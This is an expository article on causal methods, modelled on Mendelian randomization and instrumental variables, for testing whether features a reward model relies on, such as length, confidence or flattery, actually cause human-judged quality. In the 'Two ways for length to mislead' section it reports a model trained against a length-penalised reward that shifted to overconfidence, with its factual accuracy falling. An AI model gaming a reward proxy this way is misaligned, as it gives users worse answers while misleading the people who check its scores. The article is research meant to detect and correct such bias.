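# Testing whether the features a reward model relies on cause human-judged quality, using natural variation

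## Reward models, misleading correlations and the logic of Mendelian randomization

A reward model is trained on human preferences to give a language model's response a score, which is meant to predict how good people would judge the response to be. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and further training makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Human raters would be too slow and too expensive to do the scoring that this training requires.

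Responses that people like tend to share certain properties, such as length or a confident tone, and a reward model may learn to reward those properties whether or not people liked the responses because of them. A feature is a measurable property of a response (its length, the number of facts in it, its tone) or a direction in the reward model's internal activations that tracks such a property. Judged quality is the rating or choice that human raters give, which can differ from both the reward model's score and true quality. Reliance is the causal effect of a feature on the reward model's score. The question is whether the features a reward model relies on cause judged quality or merely accompany it.

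Epidemiologists face the same question about biomarkers. A substance in the blood may cause a disease, or it may only be more common in people who get the disease for other reasons. Mendelian randomization, which dates from 1986, uses inherited genetic variation to distinguish these possibilities. Language models also produce variation that is close to random, so a comparable test might work on text. Methods for each step of such a test exist in epidemiology, econometrics and machine learning, but no published study appears to have carried out all the steps on one named reward model with human ratings.

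### How a reward model learns from choices

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, set out the usual training procedure. Labelers look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then take a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust it until the numbers agree with the choices as well as possible. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that response A beats response B as

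P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Equal scores mean a probability of one half. A lead of 1 point means 73%, and a lead of 2 points 88%. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs, so a pair in which the chosen response leads by 1 point costs 0.31, and a pair in which it trails by 1 point costs 1.31.

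This loss does not take into account why a response was chosen. If longer responses win more often than they lose, raising their scores lowers the loss, at least until other features account for those wins. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) works out the mathematics for a simple case. It studies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. In the paper's linear setting, DPO reduces to logistic regression on the differences between chosen and rejected responses, as does training a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features. The paper splits the features into causal ones, which determine true utility, and spurious ones, which do not.

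Take one of each, accuracy and length, and scale both differences so that their mean square is 1. Write μ_A and μ_L for the average amounts by which chosen responses exceed rejected ones in accuracy and in length, and ρ for the average product of the two differences. Up to a constant, the solution that Moya and colleagues derive then puts on length the weight

(μ_L − ρ μ_A) / (1 − ρ²).

When ρ is zero, any average difference in length between winners and losers gives length a weight. When winners and losers are equally long on average but length and accuracy are positively correlated, length gets a negative weight. Learning starts at once because, near the starting point, the gradient for each feature is proportional to its average difference between winners and losers.

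The formula has an exception when μ_L = ρ μ_A, that is, when winners are longer by exactly the amount that their greater accuracy accounts for. The weight on length is then zero, as it is for a model with a perfect measure of everything raters care about. In *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) extend the conclusion to every feature that correlates with true value in training, which is slightly broader than the equations support. In practice the exception is probably rare, because no reward model measures accuracy perfectly. Suppose, for example, that accuracy alone decides the choice, that accuracy and length correlate at 0.5, and that noise makes up half the variance of the model's internal measure of accuracy. The best linear predictor of the accuracy difference then puts a weight of 0.43 on measured accuracy and 0.29 on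 length, although length has no effect on the choice. Without the noise, the weights would be 1 and 0.

Collecting more pairs of the same kind does not help. Moya and colleagues divide a deployed model's error into a part that shrinks as the data grow and a part that comes from the weight on spurious features, which remains however large the training set is. Thornley and colleagues stress that this problem can arise without mislabeled choices. A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows a similar effect. A hidden variable for user engagement drives both content quality and response length, and the simulated people care only about content, but the learned reward still rises when someone pads a response without changing its content.

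Reward models vary more than the theory might suggest. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on grade-school math questions. Each question had a correct answer in a concise and a verbose version (about 171 and 477 words on average) and an incorrect answer of about 184 words. An older model picked the correct answer about as often as chance when the lengths were similar, and far more often when the correct answer was the verbose one. Several newer models tended to favor shorter answers and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a verbose right one, apparently because their developers had curated the training data to counter length bias. So one cannot assume even whether a model favors longer or shorter answers.

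Human preference for length seems weak by comparison. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen responses are only slightly longer on average than rejected ones, and that the two overlap so much that length predicts the choice poorly. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) edited responses to exaggerate one of five features (length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness) and compared a strong reward model's choices with people's. Averaged over the five, the amount of the feature correlated at +0.36 with the model's choices and at −0.12 with the human ones. The human figure is based on 100 pairs per feature, and little can be inferred about length alone from the average. Still, a gap that large is a reason to ask which correlations in the training data reflect causes.

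### Two ways for length to mislead

The causal graph for length looks like this, with arrows running from cause to effect:

```
             prompt and rater
              |            |
              v            v
           length --(?)--> judged quality
              ^            ^
              |            |
       other features of the same text
```

The arrow with the question mark is the one to be tested. (The diagram omits the arrow from length to the reward model's score, whose strength is the model's reliance on length.) The other four arrows produce a correlation between length and judged quality even if the arrow being tested does not exist. The starting point of each pair of these arrows is a confounder, which influences both the feature and judged quality and so makes them correlate without one causing the other. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) makes the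 same division, with spurious attributes such as length tied to quality either through the question or through the attributes of the answer that do determine quality.

The prompt is the easier confounder to see. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, give the example of a chatbot whose users ask about homework or relationships. Answers to homework questions contain many facts, and homework users are also more engaged. Facts and engagement therefore correlate across the whole log, but adding facts to the relationship answers might not increase engagement, or might annoy people. The outcome in this example is engagement rather than a quality rating, but the same argument applies to response length and ratings.

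Raters are confounders too whenever they influence the responses they judge. Someone who wants thorough answers may ask questions that invite long ones and may also tend to give high ratings. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) treats this as confounding by user-specific objectives.

Pairwise data remove part of this problem by design. One rater compares two responses to the same prompt, so a prompt that earns high marks for any answer cannot favor either response. In the Bradley-Terry formula, anything added equally to both scores cancels. Differences between prompts in how much length matters, however, do not cancel. If most of the pairs that differ greatly in length come from requests for explanations, the data will show how length affects the judged quality of explanations, but little about its effect on other kinds of responses.

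Comparing responses to the same prompt does not remove the correlation between length and other features of the text. A response that covers more facts needs more words, and a more capable language model may write longer answers and also make fewer mistakes. In both cases, the longer response is better for a reason other than its length. These features are also the hardest to place in the causal graph, because the arrow between them and length can point either way. The facts are a confounder if a writer decides to cover five facts and the length follows, but they are part of how length has its effect if the writer decides on 500 words and fills them with facts. What counts as the effect of length depends on whether one wants the bundled effect of a longer response and everything that normally comes with it, or the isolated effect of changing length alone.

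The word "spurious" is also ambiguous. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) uses it for factors, such as length, that do not influence the true reward. Wang and colleagues draw an arrow directly from length to the human label to represent raters who are biased toward long answers. On their graph, length is spurious with respect to true quality but still a cause of the rater's choice. A test against judged quality would therefore correctly find that length has an effect. Distinguishing raters who were helped by the extra detail from those who were merely impressed by the length would require a measure of quality other than the rating.

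Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that even careful analysis of preference data cannot identify the causal features by itself, because many reward functions fit the same choices equally well. In their view, separating causal features from merely correlated ones requires something more, such as interventions, trusted labels or assumptions about what stays constant across settings. They also show what can happen when developers correct for a feature based on its correlation. They trained a small Llama model against an existing reward model and subtracted a penalty for length. Responses became shorter, as intended, but the model replaced length with other correlated features as a way of getting a high score. It began to express more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Neither happened when they trained with the penalty at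 zero.

### Random inheritance as an experiment

The direct remedy for confounding is a randomized experiment. Assigning treatment by coin toss makes the treated and untreated groups alike, on average, in every other respect, including those nobody thought to measure. For many biomarkers, such an experiment is slow, expensive or impossible. Mendelian randomization instead uses genetic variants that people inherit at random.

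People carry two copies of most genes, one from each parent. When a parent's body makes egg or sperm cells, chance decides which of the parent's own two copies goes into each cell. Suppose a mother has one ordinary copy of a gene and one variant that raises the level of some biomarker. Each of her children has an even chance of inheriting the variant from her. Inheritance happens at conception, so the child's later diet, income, exercise or illness can't affect it. The method therefore also avoids mistaking an early effect of the disease on the biomarker for a cause of the disease. The researcher then compares people who carry the variant with people who don't. If the biomarker causes the disease, carriers should have more of the disease, or less if the biomarker protects against it.

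The variant serves as an instrument, a source of variation that shifts the suspected cause, is as good as random, and affects the outcome only through that suspected cause. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mendelian Randomization Methods for Causal Inference*, state these requirements as three assumptions:

1. Relevance: the variant goes with a difference in the biomarker.
2. Independence: the variant has no association with the unmeasured confounders of biomarker and disease.
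3. Exclusion: the variant affects the disease by no route except the biomarker.

Of these, only relevance can be checked directly in the data. Independence can fail when a study mixes populations of different ancestry, because a variant may be more common in a population where the disease is also more common for unrelated reasons. It can also fail when people choose partners who resemble them, or when parents' genes shape the home the child grows up in. Exclusion fails through pleiotropy, where one variant influences several traits, if one of those other traits also affects the disease.

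Under these assumptions the size of the effect comes from a single division:

effect of biomarker on disease = (effect of variant on disease) / (effect of variant on biomarker).

To see why it works, we can write the outcome as Y = y₀ + βD + ε, where D is the biomarker, β is its effect, and ε is everything else that influences the disease, including confounders. Comparing Y with D directly gives a biased estimate of β because D and ε are correlated. Instead, we average the equation separately over carriers and non-carriers, then subtract. By independence and exclusion, ε has the same average in both groups and cancels, so the difference in average Y equals β times the difference in average D.

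Suppose carriers of a genetic variant have a biomarker level 0.5 units higher than non-carriers, and 9% of them get the disease, compared with 10% of non-carriers. Dividing the difference of −1 percentage point by 0.5 gives an estimate of 2 points less risk per unit of the biomarker. If a plain comparison of people with high and low levels had shown 5 points less risk per unit, confounders would account for the other 3. But if the variant also lowers risk by half a point through some other trait, the biomarker accounts for only the remaining half point, and its true effect is 1 point less risk per unit. Dividing by 0.5 has turned the half point from the other trait into an error of 1 point per unit. If the variant had raised the biomarker by only 0.1 units, the same half point would have distorted the estimate by 5 points per unit, so even small violations of exclusion are dangerous when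 the instrument is weak.

The derivation also used the same β for everybody. Yao and colleagues explain that the three assumptions alone do not determine the size of an effect. That requires a fourth, for instance that the effect is the same for everyone, or that the instrument does not raise the level in some people and lower it in others. Under the second of these, if people either get the treatment or don't, the ratio gives the average effect among those whose treatment the instrument changes.

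### Good and bad cholesterol

The best-known application concerns LDL and HDL cholesterol. People with high LDL have more heart attacks and people with high HDL have fewer, which led to the hope that drugs that raise HDL would prevent heart attacks. *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (Voight, Peloso et al., Lancet, 2012) tested whether each kind of cholesterol affects the risk of a heart attack.

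Voight and colleagues first tested HDL using a single variant in the gene LIPG, which encodes an enzyme that breaks down HDL. About 2.6% of people carry the variant, and their HDL is higher by roughly 0.29 standard deviations. The variant had no significant association with the other risk factors they checked, including LDL cholesterol, triglycerides (another blood fat), blood pressure, body mass and diabetes. In observational data, one standard deviation more HDL was associated with an odds ratio for heart attack of 0.62, meaning 38% lower odds. If that association were causal, carriers should have had an odds ratio of 0.87 (0.62 to the power 0.29), or about 13% less risk. In 20,913 cases and 95,407 controls, the odds ratio for carriers was 0.99, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.88 to 1.11. The study had 90% power to detect the expected reduction.

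They then combined 14 common variants associated with HDL, but not clearly with LDL or triglycerides, into a genetic score. The odds ratio for a one standard deviation increase in HDL predicted by this score was 0.93 (0.68 to 1.26), which is compatible with no effect. As a positive control, they built a similar score from 13 variants for LDL. The observational odds ratio for LDL was 1.54 and the genetic one was 2.13 (1.69 to 2.69), so the method detected an effect that drug trials had already established. Many people concluded that LDL is a cause and that HDL is only correlated with the outcome.

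The lesson about HDL has not held up in that simple form. Thomas, Wei and Tall (2021), in *Lipid and metabolic syndrome traits in coronary artery disease*, returned to the same LIPG variant with 122,733 cases of coronary artery disease, about six times as many, and found an odds ratio for carriers of 0.90 (0.86 to 0.95). That is inside the interval from 2012, and the new interval contains the 0.87 that Voight and colleagues had expected and not found. The variant does seem to protect. Variants in other genes that raise HDL, however, went with more disease:

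| What goes with the higher HDL | Odds ratio per standard deviation (95% interval) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary differences between people | 0.62 (0.58–0.66) | Voight and colleagues |
| Score of 14 variants | 0.93 (0.68–1.26) | Voight and colleagues |
| The LIPG variant, larger data | 0.64 (0.51–0.80) | Thomas and colleagues |
| Two variants in the gene LCAT | 1.28 (1.19–1.37) | Thomas and colleagues |
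| Six variants in the gene LIPC | 1.28 (1.13–1.44) | Thomas and colleagues |

(The outcome is heart attack in the rows from Voight and colleagues and coronary artery disease in the others.)

Thomas and colleagues suggest that HDL cholesterol is a proxy for the removal of cholesterol from cells in the artery wall. They propose that this removal protects the arteries and that only some ways of raising HDL reflect more of it. A commentary on the study, *Genetic evidence for independent causal relationships between metabolic biomarkers*, accepts that the result reopens the question of HDL but calls for direct experimental evidence for the mechanism.

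The HDL case raises two problems that also apply to text. First, an instrument may show no effect only because there is too little data, even with a respectable power calculation. Second, the effect of raising HDL may have no single value, because it depends on how HDL is raised. The effect of length is at least as likely to vary in this way. One can make a response longer by adding a worked example or by saying everything twice, and there is no reason why raters should treat the two alike.

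Clean instruments were also scarce. Thomas and colleagues found that 30% of the variants associated with blood lipids also affect body mass, diabetes or blood pressure, and that 47% of the HDL variants affect triglycerides. A filter strict enough to remove these pleiotropic variants left only six HDL variants. They conclude that scores built from supposedly specific variants, such as the 2012 score, are not a valid basis for the test. Even the LIPG gene has some effect on LDL, though in a direction that cannot explain the protection. Epidemiologists have since developed statistical tests for pleiotropy, which partly carry over to text.

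### From genes to responses

A language model's responses vary randomly because the model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield a different response on each run. Athey and colleagues call the resulting encounters between user and system "micro experiments". A developer can also assign an instruction at random, for example by randomly choosing which conversations have a request for friendliness in the system prompt, the text that precedes a conversation. Athey and colleagues treat this assignment as an instrument because it raises the average friendliness of responses, though it doesn't make every response friendlier.

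| Mendelian randomization | Test of a response feature | What the two have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Biomarker | Feature, such as length | The suspected cause, which may only accompany the outcome |
| Disease | Judged quality | The outcome, which has many other causes |
| Genetic variant | Random draw of a response, or randomly assigned instruction | Chance shifts the suspected cause |
| Linked genes, which lie close together and pass on together | Co-occurring features, such as length and number of facts | The shift seldom comes alone |
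| Differences in ancestry | Differences in the mix of prompts | Groups differ both in the suspected cause and in the outcome |
| Comparison of siblings | Comparison of two samples from one prompt | A shared origin, so that chance accounts for the differences |

Independence is easier to establish for text than for genes. Geneticists have to argue that a variant is as good as random in their population, and only comparisons within families come close to guaranteeing it. A developer who assigns instructions with a random number generator knows that the assignment is random, and that two samples from one prompt differ only because of random draws during sampling.

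The exclusion assumption requires that the instruction affect judged quality only through the feature under test. Part of this holds almost automatically, because a rater who sees only the response cannot react to a hidden instruction except through the text. But a request for longer answers will very likely also bring more facts, more headings and perhaps more hedging. The problem is worse for a random draw, since two samples from one prompt can differ in everything at once. Athey and colleagues accept this and define the treatment as the whole item of content, so they estimate the effect of high-feature content as the system actually produces it.

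The analogy is weakest at exclusion. For the LIPG variant, researchers checked a list of other risk factors one by one, and later work still found that the gene affects LDL. Nobody has shown that any instruction, sampling setting or other text instrument changes one feature of a response without changing anything else. But any other change that the rater reacts to must be somewhere in the text, where researchers can look for it, whereas a genetic variant may act through a pathway in the body that nobody has measured.

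## Defining the feature and the effect to be estimated

Data can answer whether length causes judged quality only once we specify how a response is made longer, because there are many ways to do it. Suppose a chatbot correctly explains why the sky is blue in 100 words. One editor expands the answer to 200 words by restating every point, and another does so by also explaining why sunsets are red and why the sky isn't violet. If raters give the original 5.0 out of 10, the padded version 4.6 and the version with extra facts 6.8, doubling the length lowers the rating by 0.4 with the first edit and raises it by 1.8 with the second.

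A researcher cannot change an answer's length without changing something else. Padding lowers the number of facts per word, and keeping that number the same means adding facts. Researchers therefore have to say what they hold fixed, and published work differs on this. Fein and colleagues hold correctness fixed. They ask only that a reward model not prefer a wrong answer because it is wordier, not that it be neutral about length in general. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides quality into desirability, which includes qualities such as trustworthiness and does not depend on length, and information mass, which does depend on length.

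The same ambiguity affects real ratings. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model produce legal work at several intended levels of quality, and the better work tended to be longer. In a follow-up with 300 matched judgments, they regenerated the weaker document to be longer than the excellent one. The preference for the excellent document fell substantially, and they estimate that about 66% of its original advantage above chance was associated with length. For example, if it had originally won 80% of comparisons, length would be associated with about 20 of the 30 percentage points above chance. They note that this could be bias or could reflect real differences in nuance and detail. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because a regenerated document may contain more substance as well as more words.

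### Bundled and isolated effects

The bundled effect of a feature includes whatever normally comes with it, and the isolated effect leaves that out. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023), in *Text-Transport*, define the bundled effect formally under the name "natural effect", and the same researchers define the isolated one in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024). Write Y(1, R) for the rating of a response that has the feature and Y(0, R) for one that lacks it, where R is the rest of the text. Then

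bundled effect = average of Y(1, R) over the R found in responses with the feature − average of Y(0, R) over the R found in responses without it,

isolated effect = average of Y(1, R) − Y(0, R) over one and the same set of R.

Neither effect includes the influence of the prompt or the rater, which the comparison has to balance in some other way.

The sky example extends to a constructed table of average ratings:

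| | Few facts | Many facts |
|---|---|---|
| Short response | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Long response | 4.6 | 6.8 |

Suppose that 75% of a model's long responses contain many facts, but only 25% of its short ones do. Long responses then average 6.25 and short ones 5.35, so the bundled effect of length is +0.90. To find the isolated effect, we compare long and short responses separately for those with few facts and those with many. Length lowers the average by 0.4 when there are few facts and raises it by 0.4 when there are many, presumably because many facts need room. If half of all responses have many facts, the isolated effect is zero. Averaged over the mix of facts found in long responses, it is +0.2, and over the mix found in short ones, −0.2. The isolated effect therefore has no single value until the researcher specifies which texts to average over. It also requires that each kind of text can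 occur both with and without the feature. A 40-word response cannot cover 20 facts, so we cannot estimate the effect of length alone for responses that cover that many, whatever data we collect.

Length and content are correlated in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of reinforcement learning against written checklists, in which criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight. Among responses to the same prompt, those that met more of these criteria tended to be longer. Criteria that require something to be absent showed no such pattern.

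There are reasons to estimate each effect. *Text-Transport* uses the example of optimism, which nearly always comes with positive emotion, so it is hard to say what optimism without the emotion would mean. The later paper gives the example of machine-written texts that contain both factual errors and inflammatory language. Someone deciding which of the two to fix learns little from their combined effect.

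### Which decision needs which effect

A developer who wants to steer a model towards a feature needs the bundled effect. If the developer adds a request for thoroughness to the system prompt, users get longer responses with whatever facts and padding come with the extra length. In the table, moving users from the model's short responses to its long ones raises the average rating by 0.90. A developer who looked only at the isolated effect, which is zero, would miss this gain. Athey and colleagues choose a bundled effect for this reason.

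To remove a bias from a reward model, a developer needs to estimate the isolated effect. A reward model that already rewards facts should also reward length only if length adds something when the facts stay the same. In the table it adds nothing on average, so any reliance on length is excess. A developer who used the bundled +0.90 to justify that reliance would be counting the facts twice. The argument is weaker if the reward model measures facts poorly and uses length to compensate. According to earlier work that Fein and colleagues cite, attempts to separate out length bias often overcorrect and make models perform worse, and this may be part of the reason.

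Researchers need to choose between the bundled and isolated effects before they collect data, because the two require different data. Ordinary model responses are enough to estimate the bundled effect. Estimating the isolated effect requires either unusual combinations, such as long responses with few facts and short ones with many, or good measurements of everything else in the text.

### One label, many texts

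Epidemiologists call this problem "multiple versions of treatment". *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernan, 2011) discusses surgery, where the result depends on the surgeon. A trial that randomly assigns patients to surgery estimates the average effect over surgeons as hospitals currently allocate them, which is what a patient who can't choose the surgeon wants to know. But any finding that surgery works better than the alternative applies to the current allocation. The best version of the alternative may be better than any surgery but too rare to affect the average much. Likewise, short responses may get lower ratings on average even if a well-chosen short answer would beat every long one.

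VanderWeele and Hernan also consider what happens when researchers split a continuous quantity at a cutoff, such as 30 minutes of exercise a day. Calling responses "long" if they exceed 200 words does the same thing. The resulting estimate compares a random draw from the model's long responses with a random draw from its short ones, so it will change if the model starts to write different long responses. If training reduced the share of long responses with many facts from 75% to 40% and left the short ones alone, the bundled effect in the table would fall from 0.90 to 0.13, even if raters judged every response as they did before. Without random assignment, an analyst also has to adjust for whatever influences both whether a response is long and what it contains, such as the topic.

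How a response came to have the feature can also matter. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* makes this point about breastfeeding, which can be exclusive or supplemented and can last for weeks or months. Mothers who start because of an intervention may do it differently from mothers who chose it themselves. Likewise, a model that has to reach a word count may write a different kind of long response from one that has a lot to explain.

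Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, work out the consequences for instruments in a linear model. Suppose that length is the sum of words that state facts and words that pad. Let β_F and β_P be the effects of one word of each kind on the rating, and let δ_F and δ_P be the numbers of such words that the instrument adds. The instrument's effect on ratings divided by its effect on length is then

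(β_F δ_F + β_P δ_P) / (δ_F + δ_P).

In the sky example, 100 words of facts added 1.8 points and 100 words of padding subtracted 0.4. Suppose that a randomly assigned instruction to explain in more depth adds 80 words of facts and 20 of padding. The estimated effect of length is then 1.36 points per 100 words. A randomly assigned instruction to write at least 300 words might instead add 20 words of facts and 80 of padding, which gives an estimate of 0.04. Both calculations are correct, but the estimates differ because the instructions add different mixes of facts and padding.

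Tsao and colleagues show that the ratio gives the effect of the planned change if every kind of word has the same effect on the rating, in which case there is no ambiguity, or if the planned change adds the different kinds of words in the same proportions as the instrument did. They call the second condition highly contrived. That seems right for economic policy, but the condition is less contrived for a developer who tests an instruction and then deploys it with the same model and a similar mix of prompts.

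### Intended, measured and perceived features

A feature such as confidence is harder to define than word count. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (Pryzant, Card and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the property that a writer intends, the property that a reader perceives, and the proxy label that a classifier or word list assigns. In the paper's causal model, the writer's intentions shape the text, the reader forms perceptions from the text, and those perceptions produce the outcome. The proxy label is also computed from the text but has no influence on the reader.

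The intended, measured and perceived properties can easily differ. A developer may instruct a model to sound confident, a classifier may give the response a high score for confidence, and a rater may find it brusque. Even a word count is only a proxy if raters react to how long a response feels, since clear headings can make 400 words seem short. Pryzant and colleagues prove that the effect of the writer's intention equals the effect of the reader's perception if readers perceive what writers intended, the text contains all the confounders, and each kind of text can occur with and without the property. When readers often misperceive the intention, a researcher has to decide which effect to estimate. The effect of the intended property is the relevant one for steering a model by instruction. To explain why raters prefer some responses, the researcher needs the effect of the perceived property,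 and can ask raters directly how confident a response sounds, perhaps using the classifier's score as an instrument for their answers.

In longer conversations, the user also influences the feature. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) describes a hypothetical study that randomly assigns people to a civil or an uncivil chatbot. A therapist assigned to the uncivil chatbot calms it down, while an internet troll insults it and the exchange escalates. The study identifies the effect of the assignment but not the effect of the incivility that occurred, because that incivility depended partly on the user. Having people rate single responses to fixed prompts avoids this problem.

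### Measurement error

Random error in measuring a feature makes its effect look smaller than it is. If the measured value is the true value plus unrelated noise, the slope from a simple regression of ratings on the measured value equals the true slope multiplied by

variance of the true feature / (variance of the true feature + variance of the noise).

Suppose that one unit of confidence raises the rating by 0.5, that confidence has variance 4 across responses, and that the classifier's noise has variance 1. The regression estimates the effect as 0.5 × 4/(4 + 1) = 0.40.

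Comparing two responses to the same prompt makes this shrinkage worse, because such responses tend to resemble each other. Suppose that 3 of the feature's 4 units of variance lie between prompts and only 1 within them. The true difference between two responses to one prompt then has a variance of 2, and the noise in that difference also has a variance of 2. The estimated slope falls to 0.25, half its true value. The comparison removes confounding by the prompt, but it can make a real effect easy to miss. Dividing an instrument's effect on judged quality by its effect on the feature avoids the shrinkage, because noise unrelated to the instrument averages out of the difference between groups.

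Pryzant and colleagues derive a similar result for yes-or-no labels. If 10% of the responses labeled confident do not seem confident to readers, and 15% of those labeled unconfident do seem confident, the estimate is 1 − 0.10 − 0.15 = 75% of the true effect, provided that the effect and the error rates are the same for all texts. The estimate has the right sign as long as the classifier does better than chance and the effect never reverses between texts. These results assume that the analyst has adjusted for everything else in the text that readers respond to. Without that adjustment, the bias can be arbitrarily large.

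They tested this on real Amazon music reviews with simulated clicks. In a deliberately difficult case, a positive review lowered the chance of a click by 14.99 percentage points, but an analysis that adjusted only for the type of product found an increase of 6.29 points. With better labels and a language model to adjust for the text, the estimate was an increase of 0.50 points, with a standard error of 1.3. The method removed most of the false increase but did not detect the real decrease. In another simulation, every method had trouble recovering the effect once fewer than 80% of the labels were correct. They also estimated how much politeness raises the chance of a timely reply to real complaints to a US financial regulator, where the true effect is unknown. Those estimates ranged from 3.0% to 10.3%, depending on the method.

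Errors that depend on other features are more dangerous than random ones. Suppose that a confidence classifier also responds to facts, so that its score is confidence plus half the number of facts. Suppose also that confidence and the number of facts are unrelated, each with a variance of 1, and that each additional fact raises the rating by one point while confidence has no effect. Regressing the rating on the classifier's score would then give a slope of 0.5/1.25 = 0.40. If confidence actually lowered the rating by 0.3 per unit, the slope would still be +0.16. More data would make these estimates more precise but would not remove the bias. To detect the problem, a researcher can have people code a sample by hand and check whether, among responses they find equally confident, those with more facts get higher classifier scores.

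### Labels for internal activations

The feature may also be a direction in the reward model's activations, which a researcher has labeled "flattery", for example, because flattering responses score high on it. Shifting the activation directly may change the reward model's score, but it cannot change raters' opinions, because they see only the text and the text stays the same. A test on people therefore needs a property of the text that corresponds to the direction, and the label is only a hypothesis about what that property is. Lin and colleagues say in *Text-Transport* that the effect of a text attribute is meaningful only if the attribute is interpretable, which human coding or a word list can ensure.

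To check the label, coders who do not know the activations can rate flattery in new responses from the language model used in the study. The activation should rise with their ratings, even among responses of similar length and friendliness. If the relationship disappears among responses with the same number of exclamation marks, the direction probably tracks punctuation or general enthusiasm, and the developer could not use evidence that people dislike flattery to judge whether the reward model is wrong to rely on the direction. If coders can't find any property that matches the direction, a researcher can still compare the quality ratings of responses that are high and low on it, but the result will be the effect of an unknown mix of properties.

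## Measuring how much the reward model relies on the feature

A researcher can test whether length raises a reward model's score by varying length directly, without relying on natural variation. Anyone with a copy of the model can run it on any text, including text that no language model would write unprompted, and can change its internal activations while it scores a response. The model also gives the same text the same score every time, so raters' tastes cannot confound the result. Measuring reliance therefore doesn't require an instrumental variable. The main difficulty is changing one feature without changing others.

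### Rewriting a response twice

The simplest approach is to sort existing responses into long and short ones and compare their average scores. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) call this the naive estimator in *RATE*. It has the same confounding as a comparison of human ratings. A better approach is to tell a language model to make each response longer or shorter without changing anything else, then compare the scores before and after. But language models also make other changes. GPT-4o, which Reber and colleagues used, nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction, so the comparison would attribute the effect of those corrections to length.

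Their method, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE), adds a second rewrite:

1. Label each response according to whether it has the feature (W = 1) or lacks it (W = 0).
2. Have a language model rewrite the response into the opposite state.
3. Have it rewrite the result back into the original state.
4. Score both rewrites with the reward model, and subtract the score of the version without the feature from the score of the version with it.
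5. Average these differences over all responses.

Write R for the score and Re(y, w) for a rewrite of response y into state w. The difference for one response is then

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if the original has the feature,

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it lacks it.

The comparison leaves out the original response's score and uses two texts that have both been through the rewriter, so neither has typos. Averaging only over responses that originally had the feature estimates its effect on such responses, and averaging over those that lacked it estimates the effect of adding it. These two estimates can differ, as they did in the sky example.

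Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a movie review starts with a vowel, a feature that should have no effect. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6. Rewriting it to start with a consonant also removed the typos and raised the score to −5.6, and rewriting it again to start with a vowel left the score at −5.6. The estimated effect of the vowel is therefore −2 if the original is compared with the first rewrite, and 0 if the two rewrites are compared. A review that started with a consonant and had no typos scored −5.2 originally, −5.2 after the first rewrite and −5.1 after the second. Averaged over these two reviews, the estimated effect of the vowel is −1.0 with one rewrite and −0.05 with two.

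The method assumes that the side effects of rewriting have the same distribution in both directions and add to the score separately from the feature. The score is then a(W, Z) + b(ξ), where W is the feature, Z is what rewriting leaves unchanged, and ξ is what it may change by accident. The expected difference between the rewrites is a(1, Z) − a(0, Z), because b(ξ) has the same average in both. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimator is unbiased under these conditions, but they present the proof as showing only that such conditions exist.

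The assumption about direction is doubtful for length, because a language model may add facts when it lengthens an answer and cut them when it shortens one. The changes in facts then do not cancel out, and the estimate lies somewhere between the isolated and the bundled effect. If additivity fails, for example because typos lower the reward more in long responses, the estimate applies to tidied-up text rather than to the responses the reward model will score.

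Reber and colleagues also print eight randomly sampled answers from ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from an online forum, with scores from a reward model called ArmoRM. The averages are:

| | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four short answers | 0.109 | 0.138 (longer) | 0.134 (shorter) |
| Four long answers | 0.123 | 0.114 (shorter) | 0.114 (longer) |

The naive estimate of the effect of length is 0.123 − 0.109 = 0.014. With one rewrite, the differences are 0.029 for the short answers and 0.009 for the long ones, or 0.019 on average. With two rewrites, they are 0.004 and 0.000, or 0.002 on average. Eight answers are too few to establish anything about ArmoRM, but they show that the estimate can depend heavily on the method.

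The second rewrite may not bring the length back down. One of the short answers lists "Smaller form factors available" as an advantage of solid-state drives. After both rewrites, the supposedly shortened answer explains that these drives are smaller than hard disks and ideal for compact devices. If the two rewritten texts differ little in length, the estimate will be small even if the reward model's score depends heavily on length. Researchers should therefore count the words in both rewrites and divide the difference in score by the difference in length.

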